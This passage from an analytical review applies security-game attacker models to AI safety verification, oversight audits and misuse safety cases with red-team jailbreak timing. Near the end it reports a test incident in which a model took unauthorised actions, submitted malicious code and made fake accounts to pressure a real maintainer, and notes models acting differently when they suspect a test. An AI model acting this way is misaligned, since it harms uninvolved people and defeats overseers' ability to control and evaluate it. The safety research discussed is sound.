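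The planner can easily find the worst case for a given plan by averaging her payoff over the attacker's best target, his best two, his best three and so on, and taking the lowest average. This works because every permitted attack pattern is a mixture of patterns that spread attacks evenly over his best K targets, so one of these even patterns is always the worst. For example, someone who attacks three targets 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time behaves like someone who picks the best target 20 per cent of the time, chooses at random between the best two 20 per cent of the time, and chooses at random among all three the other 60 per cent.

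Jiang and colleagues give an example with one patrol and three targets.

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, patrol there | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Defender, no patrol | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Attacker, patrol there | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Attacker, no patrol | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The next table compares three plans for this game. The last column gives the defender's payoff against the worst attacker who satisfies the assumption.

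| Plan | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Defender's payoff at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.15, 0.64, 0.21 | −7.45, 3.51, −7.47 | −3.80 |
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37, 0.53, 0.10 | −3.66, 1.50, −8.81 | −3.66 |
| Maximin | 0.33, 0.20, 0.47 | −4.38, −4.38, −4.38 | −4.38 |

Under the monotonic maximin plan, the attacker expects 2.61 from both target 2 and target 3, and −1.85 from target 1, so he must attack targets 2 and 3 equally often. The defender then averages −3.66, and she does no worse if he also attacks target 1. Under the SSE plan, all three targets are equally good for the attacker. The defender gets 3.51 if he attacks target 2, as the SSE assumes, but averages −3.80 if he splits his attacks evenly among the three.

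The monotonic maximin plan is also fragile because it relies on an exact tie. If an unguarded target 3 is worth 4.1 to the attacker instead of 4, an optimal attacker always goes there and the defender gets −8.81, about twice as bad as under maximin. She can guard against this by moving about two percentage points of coverage to target 3, mostly from target 2. Target 2 is then better for the attacker by half a point, and her guaranteed payoff falls only to −3.69.

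The assumption covers quantal response attackers with any λ, and groups of attackers with different λ values. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, for any plan, some reasonable form of quantal response comes arbitrarily close to the worst case, so the set is not needlessly large for such attackers. In a zero-sum game the method produces the maximin plan, so it would have changed nothing with Boston's payoffs.

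SUQR attackers can violate the assumption. They may prefer a lightly guarded gate to one with a higher expected payoff, as people did in laboratory experiments. The planner could rank targets by the fitted SUQR score instead, but she would again depend on having the right weights.

In random games with six targets, three patrols and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, the monotonic maximin plan gave the defender an average payoff of 0.37 against the worst permitted attacker. The best quantal response plan gave 0.10, the SSE 0.03 and maximin −0.03. Monotonic maximin maximises this worst-case payoff, so it had to score highest, and only the size of the gap is informative. When Jiang and colleagues added random errors to the attacker's payoffs, the gap shrank, and with larger errors monotonic maximin had no significant advantage.

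It is also slow, because the ranking of targets changes with the plan and the solver has to consider every pair of targets. Solving a game with ten targets took 446 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for the SSE. A looser version assumes only that the attacker strikes his best target at least as often as any other. It solved games with 70 targets in about two seconds, but its plans are more cautious.

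### Ranges for payoffs, coverage and behaviour

A planner who knows more can replace each doubtful number with a range. In the earlier game with the famous building (target 1) and the pumping station (target 2), suppose an unguarded station is worth between 2 and 4 to an optimal attacker. If the defender covers the building with a probability just below 0.6, the attacker prefers the building throughout that range. Her expected loss is then 0.80, compared with 0.67 if she knew the value was exactly 3. By accepting the extra 0.13, she avoids the risk of losing more than 12.

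Ranges for the coverage need more care, because errors by the crews and errors by the attacker have different effects. Jain, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, analyse a method called RECON that handles both. The actual coverage of a target may differ from the plan by up to e, and the coverage that the attacker perceives may differ from the actual coverage by up to o. RECON treats target t as a possible choice if

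A(t) at coverage c(t) − e − o is at least A(s) at coverage c(s) + e + o, for every other target s.

Target t could look best to the attacker if every error made t more attractive and the other targets less so. For each target that could look best, RECON calculates the defender's payoff at coverage c(t) − e, because a missing patrol can't stop an attack. It then uses a mixed-integer linear program to maximise the lowest of these payoffs.

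With an observation error of o = 0.05 and no execution error, the defender in the two-target game covers the building with a probability just below 0.62, and her expected loss is at most 0.77. With an execution error of e = 0.05 and no observation error, she uses the same coverage, but her expected loss can reach 0.87. Both errors can change which target the attacker chooses, but an execution error also leaves the building less protected when he attacks it.

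Small errors can substantially lower the defender's payoff in larger games. In Jain and colleagues' example with five targets and one patrol, the defender expects −0.31 without errors. Observation errors of two percentage points lower her guaranteed payoff to −0.49, and execution errors of the same size lower it to −0.60. If she allows for both kinds of error at five points each, she can guarantee only −1.70, which is about 70 per cent of the way from −0.31 to the maximin payoff of −2.31.

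RECON is pessimistic because it assumes that every error hurts the defender at once. The Boston simulations drew errors at random, which better describes crews who occasionally miss a patrol. RECON better suits persistent faults, such as a boat that never reaches the outer harbour in bad weather. A station can estimate e by comparing its logs with the schedule, but there is no obvious way to measure the margin ε that COBRA needs.

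Behavioural parameters can have ranges too. As Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, behavioural models usually assume plenty of data, which is a doubtful assumption in wildlife protection. A planner with few records might accept any SUQR weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ within certain intervals and choose the plan with the highest value of

min Σ q(t; w) × D(t), taken over all weights w in the intervals,

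where q(t; w) is the attack probability that SUQR gives for those weights.

The two-target game shows how much the width of the interval matters. If the planner uses quantal response and allows λ to lie between 0.5 and 4, the range from Boston, her best guarantee is an expected loss of 1.81, barely better than the 1.82 that maximin guarantees without any behavioural model. If she could rule out values below 1, her guarantee would improve to 1.56. The upper end of the range hardly matters here, because she loses most to a careless attacker, who sometimes attacks the pumping station.

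### Minimax regret

Planning for the worst model in a range can lead to avoidable losses. The worst-case plan for λ between 0.5 and 4 covers the building with a probability of only 0.125. If the attacker's λ is actually 4, the defender's expected loss is 1.75, compared with 1.01 under a plan made for that value.

Minimax regret scores a plan by this kind of shortfall. The regret of plan c under model θ is

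R(c, θ) = max D(c′, θ) − D(c, θ), with the maximum taken over all plans c′,

and the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

| Rule, for λ from 0.5 to 4 | Coverage of target 1 | Expected loss, λ = 0.5 | Expected loss, λ = 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0.125 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Minimax regret | 0.31 | 2.19 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

With minimax regret, the planner accepts a somewhat larger loss against a careless attacker in return for a much smaller one against a careful attacker. This is useful if she thinks both attackers are plausible but can't say how likely each is. It is less suitable if she must keep her expected loss below a fixed limit, because regret measures only how far she falls short of the best plan, which may itself be poor.

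Minimax regret is also sensitive to attackers who pose little danger. If the planner extends the range of λ to include an optimal attacker, the worst-case plan stays the same, but the minimax regret plan raises coverage of the building to about 0.35, because a plan designed for an optimal attacker would have done so well against him. Both the upper and lower limits of the range she chooses therefore affect the minimax regret plan.

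### Uncertain predictions in wildlife parks

PAWS deals with uncertainty in a simpler way. Its Gaussian processes give each prediction a variance, and Xu and colleagues use this to mark down cells where the model is unsure. If g is the predicted chance of finding poaching in a cell at a given patrol effort, and v is the variance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the planner gives the cell a score of

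g − b × g × v.

The number b ranges from 0, where uncertainty has no effect on the score, to 1, where it lowers the score most. The program then looks for the patrol routes with the highest total score.

Suppose a team can visit only one of two cells. The model predicts a 30 per cent chance of a find in cell A, with an uncertainty of 0.6, and a 25 per cent chance in cell B, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With b = 0 the team goes to A. With b = 1 the scores are 0.12 for A and 0.225 for B, so the team goes to B.

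The 30 per cent average gain in predicted snare detection comes from using the formula that includes the penalty to score both the plans made with it and those made without it. In the two-cell example, this comparison gives a gain of 88 per cent even though the predicted chance of a find falls from 30 to 25 per cent. The 30 per cent figure therefore measures how much the penalty changed the plans rather than how many more snares rangers found.

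Unlike planning against a correct uncertainty set, the penalty does not guarantee a minimum number of finds. It also steers rangers away from places that nobody has searched, so records there stay sparse. Xu and colleagues suggest that planners could use the same variances to send patrols to those places to collect data. They say this would be most worthwhile where the penalty changes the plan a lot.

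### Why better predictions need not give better patrols

All these methods assume that the model will be wrong and try to limit the damage. Planners can also try to improve the model, and researchers have usually judged improvement by how accurately a model predicts attacks. *Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether more accurate models lead to better plans.

They began with the earlier 24-target experiment on quantal response and SUQR. The model that predicted the players' choices better also produced the better plan in 85 or 91 per cent of comparisons, depending on how they measured prediction error. They then ran an experiment in which 394 online players crossed road networks to reach one of three destinations, while the defender placed checkpoints on the roads. In this experiment, accuracy and the defender's payoff were strongly correlated in the expected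 direction in only 22 to 24 per cent of cases.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the first experiment had only two models and chance would have given 50 per cent. In the second, Ford and colleagues required a strong correlation across several models, which chance would produce perhaps one time in ten. Accuracy therefore probably helped a little in the networks too, but it was a poor guide to choosing a plan.

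Models trained on more varied data were more reliable. In one training set, players saw 50 different combinations of reward and coverage, and in another of about the same size, they saw 86. With the more varied set, the share of strong correlations roughly doubled. This fits the earlier evidence that a planner learns more from varied patrol plans than from many attacks against similar ones.

A model's accuracy can mislead because errors of the same size can be harmless or harmful depending on where they fall. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) proves this for games with two targets and one patrol. Suppose the targets are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to an optimal attacker, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. One model estimates the values as 0.5 and 0.5, and another as 0.7 and 0.3, so both are off by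 0.1 at each target. With the first model, the defender splits the patrol evenly, the attacker chooses the more valuable target, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5. With the second, the defender covers the more valuable target 70 per cent of the time, the attacker chooses the other, and the expected loss is 0.7.

The usual accuracy measures can't distinguish these two models, so Perrault and colleagues train their model on the quality of the resulting plan instead. A neural network predicts how attractive each target is, and the program computes the best patrol plan for those predictions. It estimates how well that plan would do against the recorded attackers, then adjusts the network to raise the estimate. This requires calculating how a small change in the predictions would change the best plan, which the program does using a simpler approximation of the planning problem near its solution.

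The records show how attackers responded to the old patrols but not how they would respond to new ones. Perrault and colleagues use SUQR to estimate the response to new patrols. Its score is a sum, so if they know the weight on coverage, they can subtract the effect of the old coverage from the attack record and add the effect of the new coverage.

On recorded choices from the SUQR experiments, the new method's prediction error was 2 to 20 per cent higher than that of a network trained for accuracy, but its plans gave the defender a higher payoff in most settings, by up to 33 per cent with eight targets and 66 per cent with 24. The gain was largest when the training data had only one attack per game. In simulations, the gap closed as the amount of data grew, because a nearly perfect model gives a nearly perfect plan whatever its training goal. The new method seems to do better because its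 errors are smaller at the targets that matter most to the defender, though larger elsewhere.

No new players faced these plans. Perrault and colleagues calculated the payoffs by assuming that the players would respond to different coverage as SUQR predicts, with a fixed weight of −8.23. Their method therefore helps a planner who has the right form of behaviour model but too little data. If the form is wrong, the training will optimise for the wrong goal.

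### Ties and misjudged attackers

Some errors matter less than the way a plan handles ties. Rahman and colleagues give a formula for how much an SSE overstates its value when the attacker splits his attacks evenly among tied targets:

overstatement = highest D(t) among the tied targets − average D(t) among them.

In the three-target game above, the overstatement is 3.51 − (−3.80), or about 7.3 points. In Rahman and colleagues' main game, which places decoys on a network of 16 computers and devices, five targets tie and the overstatement is about half a point. When they value the same targets with an older scoring system, nine targets tie, with defender payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7, and the overstatement is about 17 points.

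They also tested what happens when the planner misjudges λ. In each of four games, they computed plans for six assumed values of λ between 0.5 and 50 and tried each plan against attackers with each of the six values. The quantal response plan beat the SSE plan, which relies on favourable ties, in all 144 combinations, even when the planner assumed 50 and the true value was 0.5.

Rahman and colleagues also ran a harder test, using attackers whose choices might not follow the quantal response formula. They fixed the plan for λ = 2 and ran it against 18 simulated attackers. Some made errors that followed a bell curve, and others accepted any target close enough to the best. The quantal response plan won against 12, was practically level against two, and lost against the other four by 0.12 to 0.24 points. Those four always or often picked the target that looked best to them, which is close to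 what the SSE assumes.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence of a benefit than the percentage gains, which depend on where the payoff scale puts zero. Rahman and colleagues' headline gains of 46 to 175 per cent come from a separate set of 25 games with payoffs on different scales. In the 36 comparisons for the main game, the gains were 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1 per cent. If every payoff in the main game were 76 points higher, the plans and attacks would stay the same, but a gain of half a point would be about 35 per cent.

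The tests are entirely simulated, and both networks use the same eight software vulnerabilities. The tests also leave out MATCH and monotonic maximin, so they are evidence only that quantal response improves on the SSE. The exact λ seems to matter little in these tests. Plans designed for the whole range of λ averaged −77.22 in the main game, compared with −77.25 for the plan with λ = 2 and −77.44 for the SSE.

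### Attackers who imitate someone else

A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can try to learn his payoffs instead of guarding against every possibility. This is easier if the attacker makes mistakes as quantal response predicts, because his choices then reveal how much he likes each target, not only which one he likes best. Wu and colleagues prove that a defender who could see such an attacker's exact choice probabilities would need to try only as many different plans as she has possible actions to learn his payoffs. Learning from an optimal attacker takes exponentially many plans in the worst case.

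However, an attacker who knows that the defender is learning can mislead her. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes attackers who consistently act as if they had someone else's payoffs. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) work out which payoffs an attacker should imitate.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if either attack succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to cover A three quarters of the time. He then attacks A and gains 0.75 on average, while she loses 0.25. If he instead behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him, she learns to cover each target half the time. He attacks A for an average gain of 1.5, and her expected loss doubles to 0.5. She cannot tell from his behaviour that he is deceiving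 her.

The even split is the defender's maximin plan, which she could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that misleading her into a maximin plan is always among the attacker's best deceptions, provided he can imitate an attacker with any payoffs and does so consistently. Deception therefore doesn't reduce her payoff below the maximin level, but it can eliminate everything she hoped to gain from her data.

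Their countermeasure is for the defender to commit in advance to a plan for each kind of attacker she thinks she has found. In the example, she could cover A with probability 0.74 if he seems to value A at 3, and 0.51 if he seems to value both targets equally. An honest attacker who values A at 3 then attacks A and gains 0.78. If he pretends to value them equally, he has to attack B, because B has slightly less coverage and anyone with those payoffs would choose it. He then gains only 0.51, so he does better by being honest, and her expected loss is 0.26 instead of 0.5. Against an attacker who really values them equally, the policy raises her expected loss by just 0.01.

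Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, and a rougher method, inspired by quantal response, for when the defender can't list the possible types of attacker. In their simulations, both did much better than ignoring the deception. The policy works only if the attacker knows about it, believes the defender will stick to it, and cares enough about future attacks to accept losses now to keep up the pretence. An organised group watching one port for years might meet these conditions. Many separate poachers seem less likely to, because each would bear the losses from his own deception while the others shared the benefit.

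## What the experience supports for adversaries in AI safety verification

Patrols planned with a wrong attacker model may still catch someone. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system is safe have less room for error, because a valid proof that assumes a wrong attacker model can still reach a conclusion that is false in the real world.

### Where the attacker enters a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) first set out the general framework for such proofs. A guaranteed-safe system needs three things besides the AI. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including other people and machines. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit, but the proof holds only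 relative to the world model.

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the original, but without certain kinds of security hole. The world model has to define "what the attacker can/cannot do". It might allow the attacker to send the program any input but not to tamper with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which a model like that would leave out.

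Unlike the patrol models, which describe habits, this attacker model lists abilities. A world model must also describe habits if the system's safety depends on how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check each one, which is the same idea as an uncertainty set.

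The framework has had mixed fortunes since 2024. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it but describes formal world models as "challenging to construct". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme partly to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. General-purpose AI had also improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA (2025), it probably would not have selected a team for the training work anyway. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

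Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that trust increasingly depends on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". An attacker model is one of those assumptions.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof can cover an attacker in three ways, each with a counterpart in patrol planning.

| Guarantee | What the verifier shows | Patrol counterpart | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every action | Harm is unlikely enough whatever the attacker does | Maximin plan | He does something missing from the list of actions |
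| For every attacker in a set | Harm is unlikely enough under each attacker model in the set | Plan against an uncertainty set | His behaviour lies outside the set |
| On average under a fitted model | Harm is unlikely enough if he behaves as the model predicts | Quantal response plan with a fitted λ | He chooses harmful actions more often than predicted |

*Containment Verification* (2026) gives an example of a guarantee that covers every action. Its proof holds whatever an untrusted AI model attempts, provided that all the model's effects on the outside world pass through a verified boundary. Few systems that deal with the public can meet this standard. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may need models of differing rigour, such as strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

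A fitted model gives the weakest guarantee, and simple arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose the true and modelled distributions of attacker behaviour never differ by more than 0.01 in the probability they give to any event. Statisticians call this largest difference the total variation distance. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm under the model is at most 0.0001, then

true probability of harm ≤ 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101.

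This is 101 times the proved figure. Even a proof that harm is impossible under the model would only lower the limit to 0.01. So once the proof is reasonably strong, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the attacker model.

Real attackers could reach the limit. Suppose harm follows whenever an attacker takes one particular route, which the model gives a probability of 0.0001. If the true probability is 0.0101, so is the probability of harm, and the model can still be within 0.01 of the truth for every event. Random modelling errors would be spread over many routes, most of them harmless, but an attacker who is looking for the harmful route concentrates the error there.

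Few attacker models are accurate to within one percentage point. If 300 recorded attacks include none by the harmful route, a planner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of attackers use it. To lower that bound to 0.01 per cent, she needs about 30,000 recorded attacks, again with none by that route. Both calculations are valid only if the attacks are independent and attackers never change their habits, and they cover only one route, which she has to name in advance. The records must also come from attackers facing the safeguards she wants to verify, since different safeguards may push attackers towards the harmful route.

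Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 99 per cent for one step but 37 per cent for a hundred, and an AI agent can easily take a hundred steps on a long task.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is more convincing for physics than for adversaries. Publishing a model of a bridge does not change how the bridge behaves, but an attacker who has read a safety argument can choose the route it rates least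 likely. People who mean no harm can also adapt. Drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and a record of a million safe test miles would then no longer apply.

### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues, who proposed in February 2026 that AI overseers use security games, describe three applications and the obstacles to each.

| Application | What the defender allocates | What the attacker chooses | Main obstacles |
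|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training data | Checks on data and the people who supply it | Which data to corrupt | Estimating how much each corrupted item changes the AI model; collusion among suppliers; changing data; attackers who see part of the audit plan |
| Evaluating a model | Human and AI reviewers across fields such as coding, medicine and law | A lightly reviewed field | Payoffs that reflect rare disasters; reviewers with different weaknesses; tasks that combine several skills; few records of attacks |
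| Deploying models | More and less reliable models across tasks | A task given to a weaker model | Unknown risks that must be learned during use; open-ended tasks; rapidly changing payoffs; decisions in real time |

Auditing training data seems well justified, because a little corruption can do a lot of damage. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which around 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model, regardless of the size of its training set. In other studies, attackers shifted a model's outputs by corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the human judgements used to train it. Auditors can't recheck all the data, and an attacker who knows which items they always skip can corrupt those. Randomising the audits solves this problem of predictability, as it does for checkpoints.

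In their proposal, which contains no experiments, Kim and colleagues point to the record of security games at the airport, on flights and in ports. Those deployments are good evidence that organisations can use randomised schedules, but the Boston evaluation could not show whether the attacker model was right.

A more basic difficulty is that the attacker in these games need not be a person. Kim and colleagues use the attacker to represent either someone exploiting weak spots or uncertainty about where the AI will fail. The two call for different plans. Suppose one reviewer can check either coding or medicine each week and catches every failure in the field she checks. Accidental failures in coding happen in 20 per cent of weeks and do 1 unit of harm, while those in medicine happen in 1 per cent of weeks and do 10 units. If accidents are the only danger, she should always check coding, which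 leaves an expected harm of 0.10 units a week.

Now suppose an attacker can cause a failure in either field and wants to do as much damage as possible. If she always checks coding, he attacks medicine and the loss is 10. The maximin plan sends her to medicine ten weeks in eleven, which limits the expected loss from an attack to 0.91 but raises the expected loss from accidents to 0.19. It is better only if the chance of an attack in a given week is above 1 per cent. Accidents don't move to the field she neglects, so she wastes checks if she models them as an attacker.

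### Attackers in misuse safety cases

Developers also need attacker models when they argue that people can't easily misuse an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The attacker in this example is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

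The developer first pays a red team, people who try to get round the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the probability of success after time t. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker needs ten weeks of work with an unprotected assistant and ten more to get round the safeguards, the chance of success that he would have had after ten weeks comes only after twenty. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the extra risk for which the developer is responsible.

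The red team measures the delay, but the estimate of attackers' patience comes from expert judgement, as the range for λ did in Boston. In the ten-week example, suppose that 10 per cent of attackers are still trying after ten weeks and that their chance of success stays the same once they have finished the necessary work. The value of the safeguards then depends on how many of them keep trying for another ten weeks.

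| Assumption about patience | Still trying after 20 weeks | Reduction in risk from safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers fall tenfold every ten weeks | 1% | 90% |
| Numbers halve each time the period doubles | 5% | 50% |
| Anyone who lasts ten weeks never gives up | 10% | None |

The same red-team result can therefore support very different conclusions.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model. They list six assumptions, "some of which are false", and think a developer can make them conservative. One is that novices will make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, so attackers adapt only by spending more time. Another is that attempts are independent, although attackers may share a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards.

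They also require red-team members to be more capable on average than individual novices. This condition is sensible, but it doesn't account for how many novices there are. If each of ten red-team members has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular jailbreak in a month, the team has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. Ten thousand novices who each have only a 0.1 per cent chance are almost certain to find it if they search independently.

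Clymer and colleagues recognise that many more people will search for jailbreaks after release. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, so a month is enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers or make them start sooner. The designers of the Los Angeles airport program would have objected to this assumption because they expected attackers to go wherever protection was weakest.

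*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures attackers' effort in dollars. It compares a "smart" attacker, who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply before testing them fully, with a "blind" one, who tests every candidate in full. Where no candidate worked, it estimates with 95 per cent confidence that finding a jailbreak that works on most requests of a given kind would cost at least $14,200. That is less than half the budget of the richest novice in the safety case. The figure depends on the search method, so an attacker with a better one might pay less.

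### How AI agents choose

Attackers may increasingly leave the choice of target to AI agents, and an agent may also attack without anyone asking it to. If the agent runs on a language model, the model's temperature setting does not measure how rational the agent is, even though the model chooses each word with the same exponential formula as quantal response and temperature works like 1/λ. The scores in the model's formula reflect what it learned about which words should come next, not the expected payoff from an attack.

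Researchers have also estimated λ from language models' choices in games. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) sets λ equal to γ × k, where k is the number of steps ahead the agent reasons and γ adjusts for the setting. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also fits λ, but its estimate for a bluffing game depends on an assumed belief about how often the opponent will challenge a claim. The paper therefore warns against treating that estimate as a basic property of the player or comparing it with λ values for humans.

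Other results suggest that a single λ would not carry over between settings. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), how many steps ahead a language model reasons depends mainly on the kind of game. To reproduce the spread of human choices, researchers need a mixture of players who reason to different depths, not one player with random errors. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) found that payoffs changed with an agent's assigned personality and with whether it knew that the game had several rounds. An attacker can change both by rewriting a prompt. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) avoids λ by describing each side with the language model's own distribution of responses, but treats that distribution as fixed.

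The most detailed evidence of an AI agent choosing to attack comes from an accident during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

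Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

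Planners at the airport and the port relied on experts to say what attackers wanted. A planner can ask an AI agent directly what it wants, but in this case its answers would have led the planner to predict far fewer attacks than the agent made.

The results also changed between model versions. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. An attacker model fitted to Mythos 5 would have predicted Opus 5.5's behaviour badly, although the same company made both.

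It is unclear how much safer the newer model is. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models and that Mythos 5 was an outlier, which suggests a real improvement. But Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected a test more often. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

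This problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites company figures showing that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. A planner who fits an attacker model to such tests therefore can't be sure even of the direction of the error.

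### Worst-case models against behavioural ones

The strongest reason to plan for the worst is that attackers adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model of attackers fitted to those tests would have described how the testers behaved rather than how these users did. Kim and colleagues add that attack data are limited, which was also the problem in Boston.

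Irreversible harm strengthens the case. Even in the repeated poaching experiment, plans based on SUQR did not always recover their early losses in later rounds. A developer can't rely on later rounds to make up for an attack that kills thousands of people.

The main argument for behavioural models is that a worst-case limit may be too high to be useful. Against attackers who never give up, the safeguards in the ten-week example appear worthless, as would safeguards that caused twice the delay. A developer who planned only for such attackers would have no reason to choose the stronger ones. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

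The patrol experience also suggests that a very capable attacker may not be the most harmful one. In the game with the building and the pumping station, which was not zero-sum, a slightly careless attacker did far more damage than an optimal one. The same could happen with AI. A skilled extortionist who uses an AI tool to lock a hospital's records has a reason to keep them recoverable, because he wants the hospital to pay. A careless one using the same tool might destroy them, which would earn him nothing and do more harm. The Mythos 5 incident also looks like a harmful mistake. A flawless agent would have left the unconnected maintainer alone, because attacking them presumably could not have helped it retrieve the data.

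The choice therefore depends partly on whether the attacker's gains match the defender's losses. If they do, planning for an optimal attacker is safe, and a behavioural model helps only when such an attacker is unlikely (below about 20 per cent in the earlier zero-sum example). Otherwise, assuming an optimal attacker is only one possible behavioural model, and a worst-case guarantee must also cover careless attackers.

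### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons from patrol planning depend on features of poaching that misuse of AI doesn't share.

| | Poachers | People misusing an AI system | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attacks | Years of snares, though rangers miss most of them | Red-team trials and logs of jailbreaks | As many simulated runs as testers can afford |
| Main flaw in the records | Finds depend on where rangers went | Paid testers stand in for real attackers | The agent may recognise a test |
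| Possible choices | Cells on a map | Open-ended requests | Open-ended actions |
| How habits change | Mostly person by person | Quickly, if someone shares a jailbreak | In every copy at once, with a new version |

**One lesson is to cover every action where the harm would be intolerable.** Dalrymple and colleagues draw this lesson when they rank a specification that holds in all possible worlds above any world model. It transfers from poachers to AI better than any other lesson because it uses no records of behaviour. Its weakness is that it depends on a complete list of actions. A park has a fixed number of cells, but Kim and colleagues observe that an AI system's tasks are open-ended, so an attacker may find an action that nobody listed.

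**Otherwise, verification should use a set of attackers that includes careless ones.** Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using a set. Including careless attackers is an inference from the patrol games, for both people and AI agents. For agents, the set should probably also include the behaviour of earlier versions, since a developer can't assume that the next model will resemble Opus 5.5 more than Mythos 5. This is also an inference, and including earlier behaviour gives no protection against a version unlike any before it.

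**Developers should use fitted models to direct effort, not to certify safety.** No source here states this rule, but the evidence from parks and the 0.0101 calculation both support it. A warden who follows a model and sends rangers to the wrong valley for a month loses some patrol time but gains new records. A developer who sends reviewers to the wrong field can also correct the mistake. If the developer releases a dangerous system because of the same model, the release may be impossible to undo. A developer can reserve enough reviewers to keep the worst case tolerable and use the fitted model to allocate the rest.

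**The variety of records matters, not just the number.** This lesson comes from studies of how much data patrol planners need, and applying it to AI is an inference. Testers of AI agents can follow it much more easily than wardens can, because they can run the same agent many times and change one fact at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with their edits, and also built 100 different simulated scenarios. But if an agent behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, even many scenarios may reveal little about how it acts in real use.

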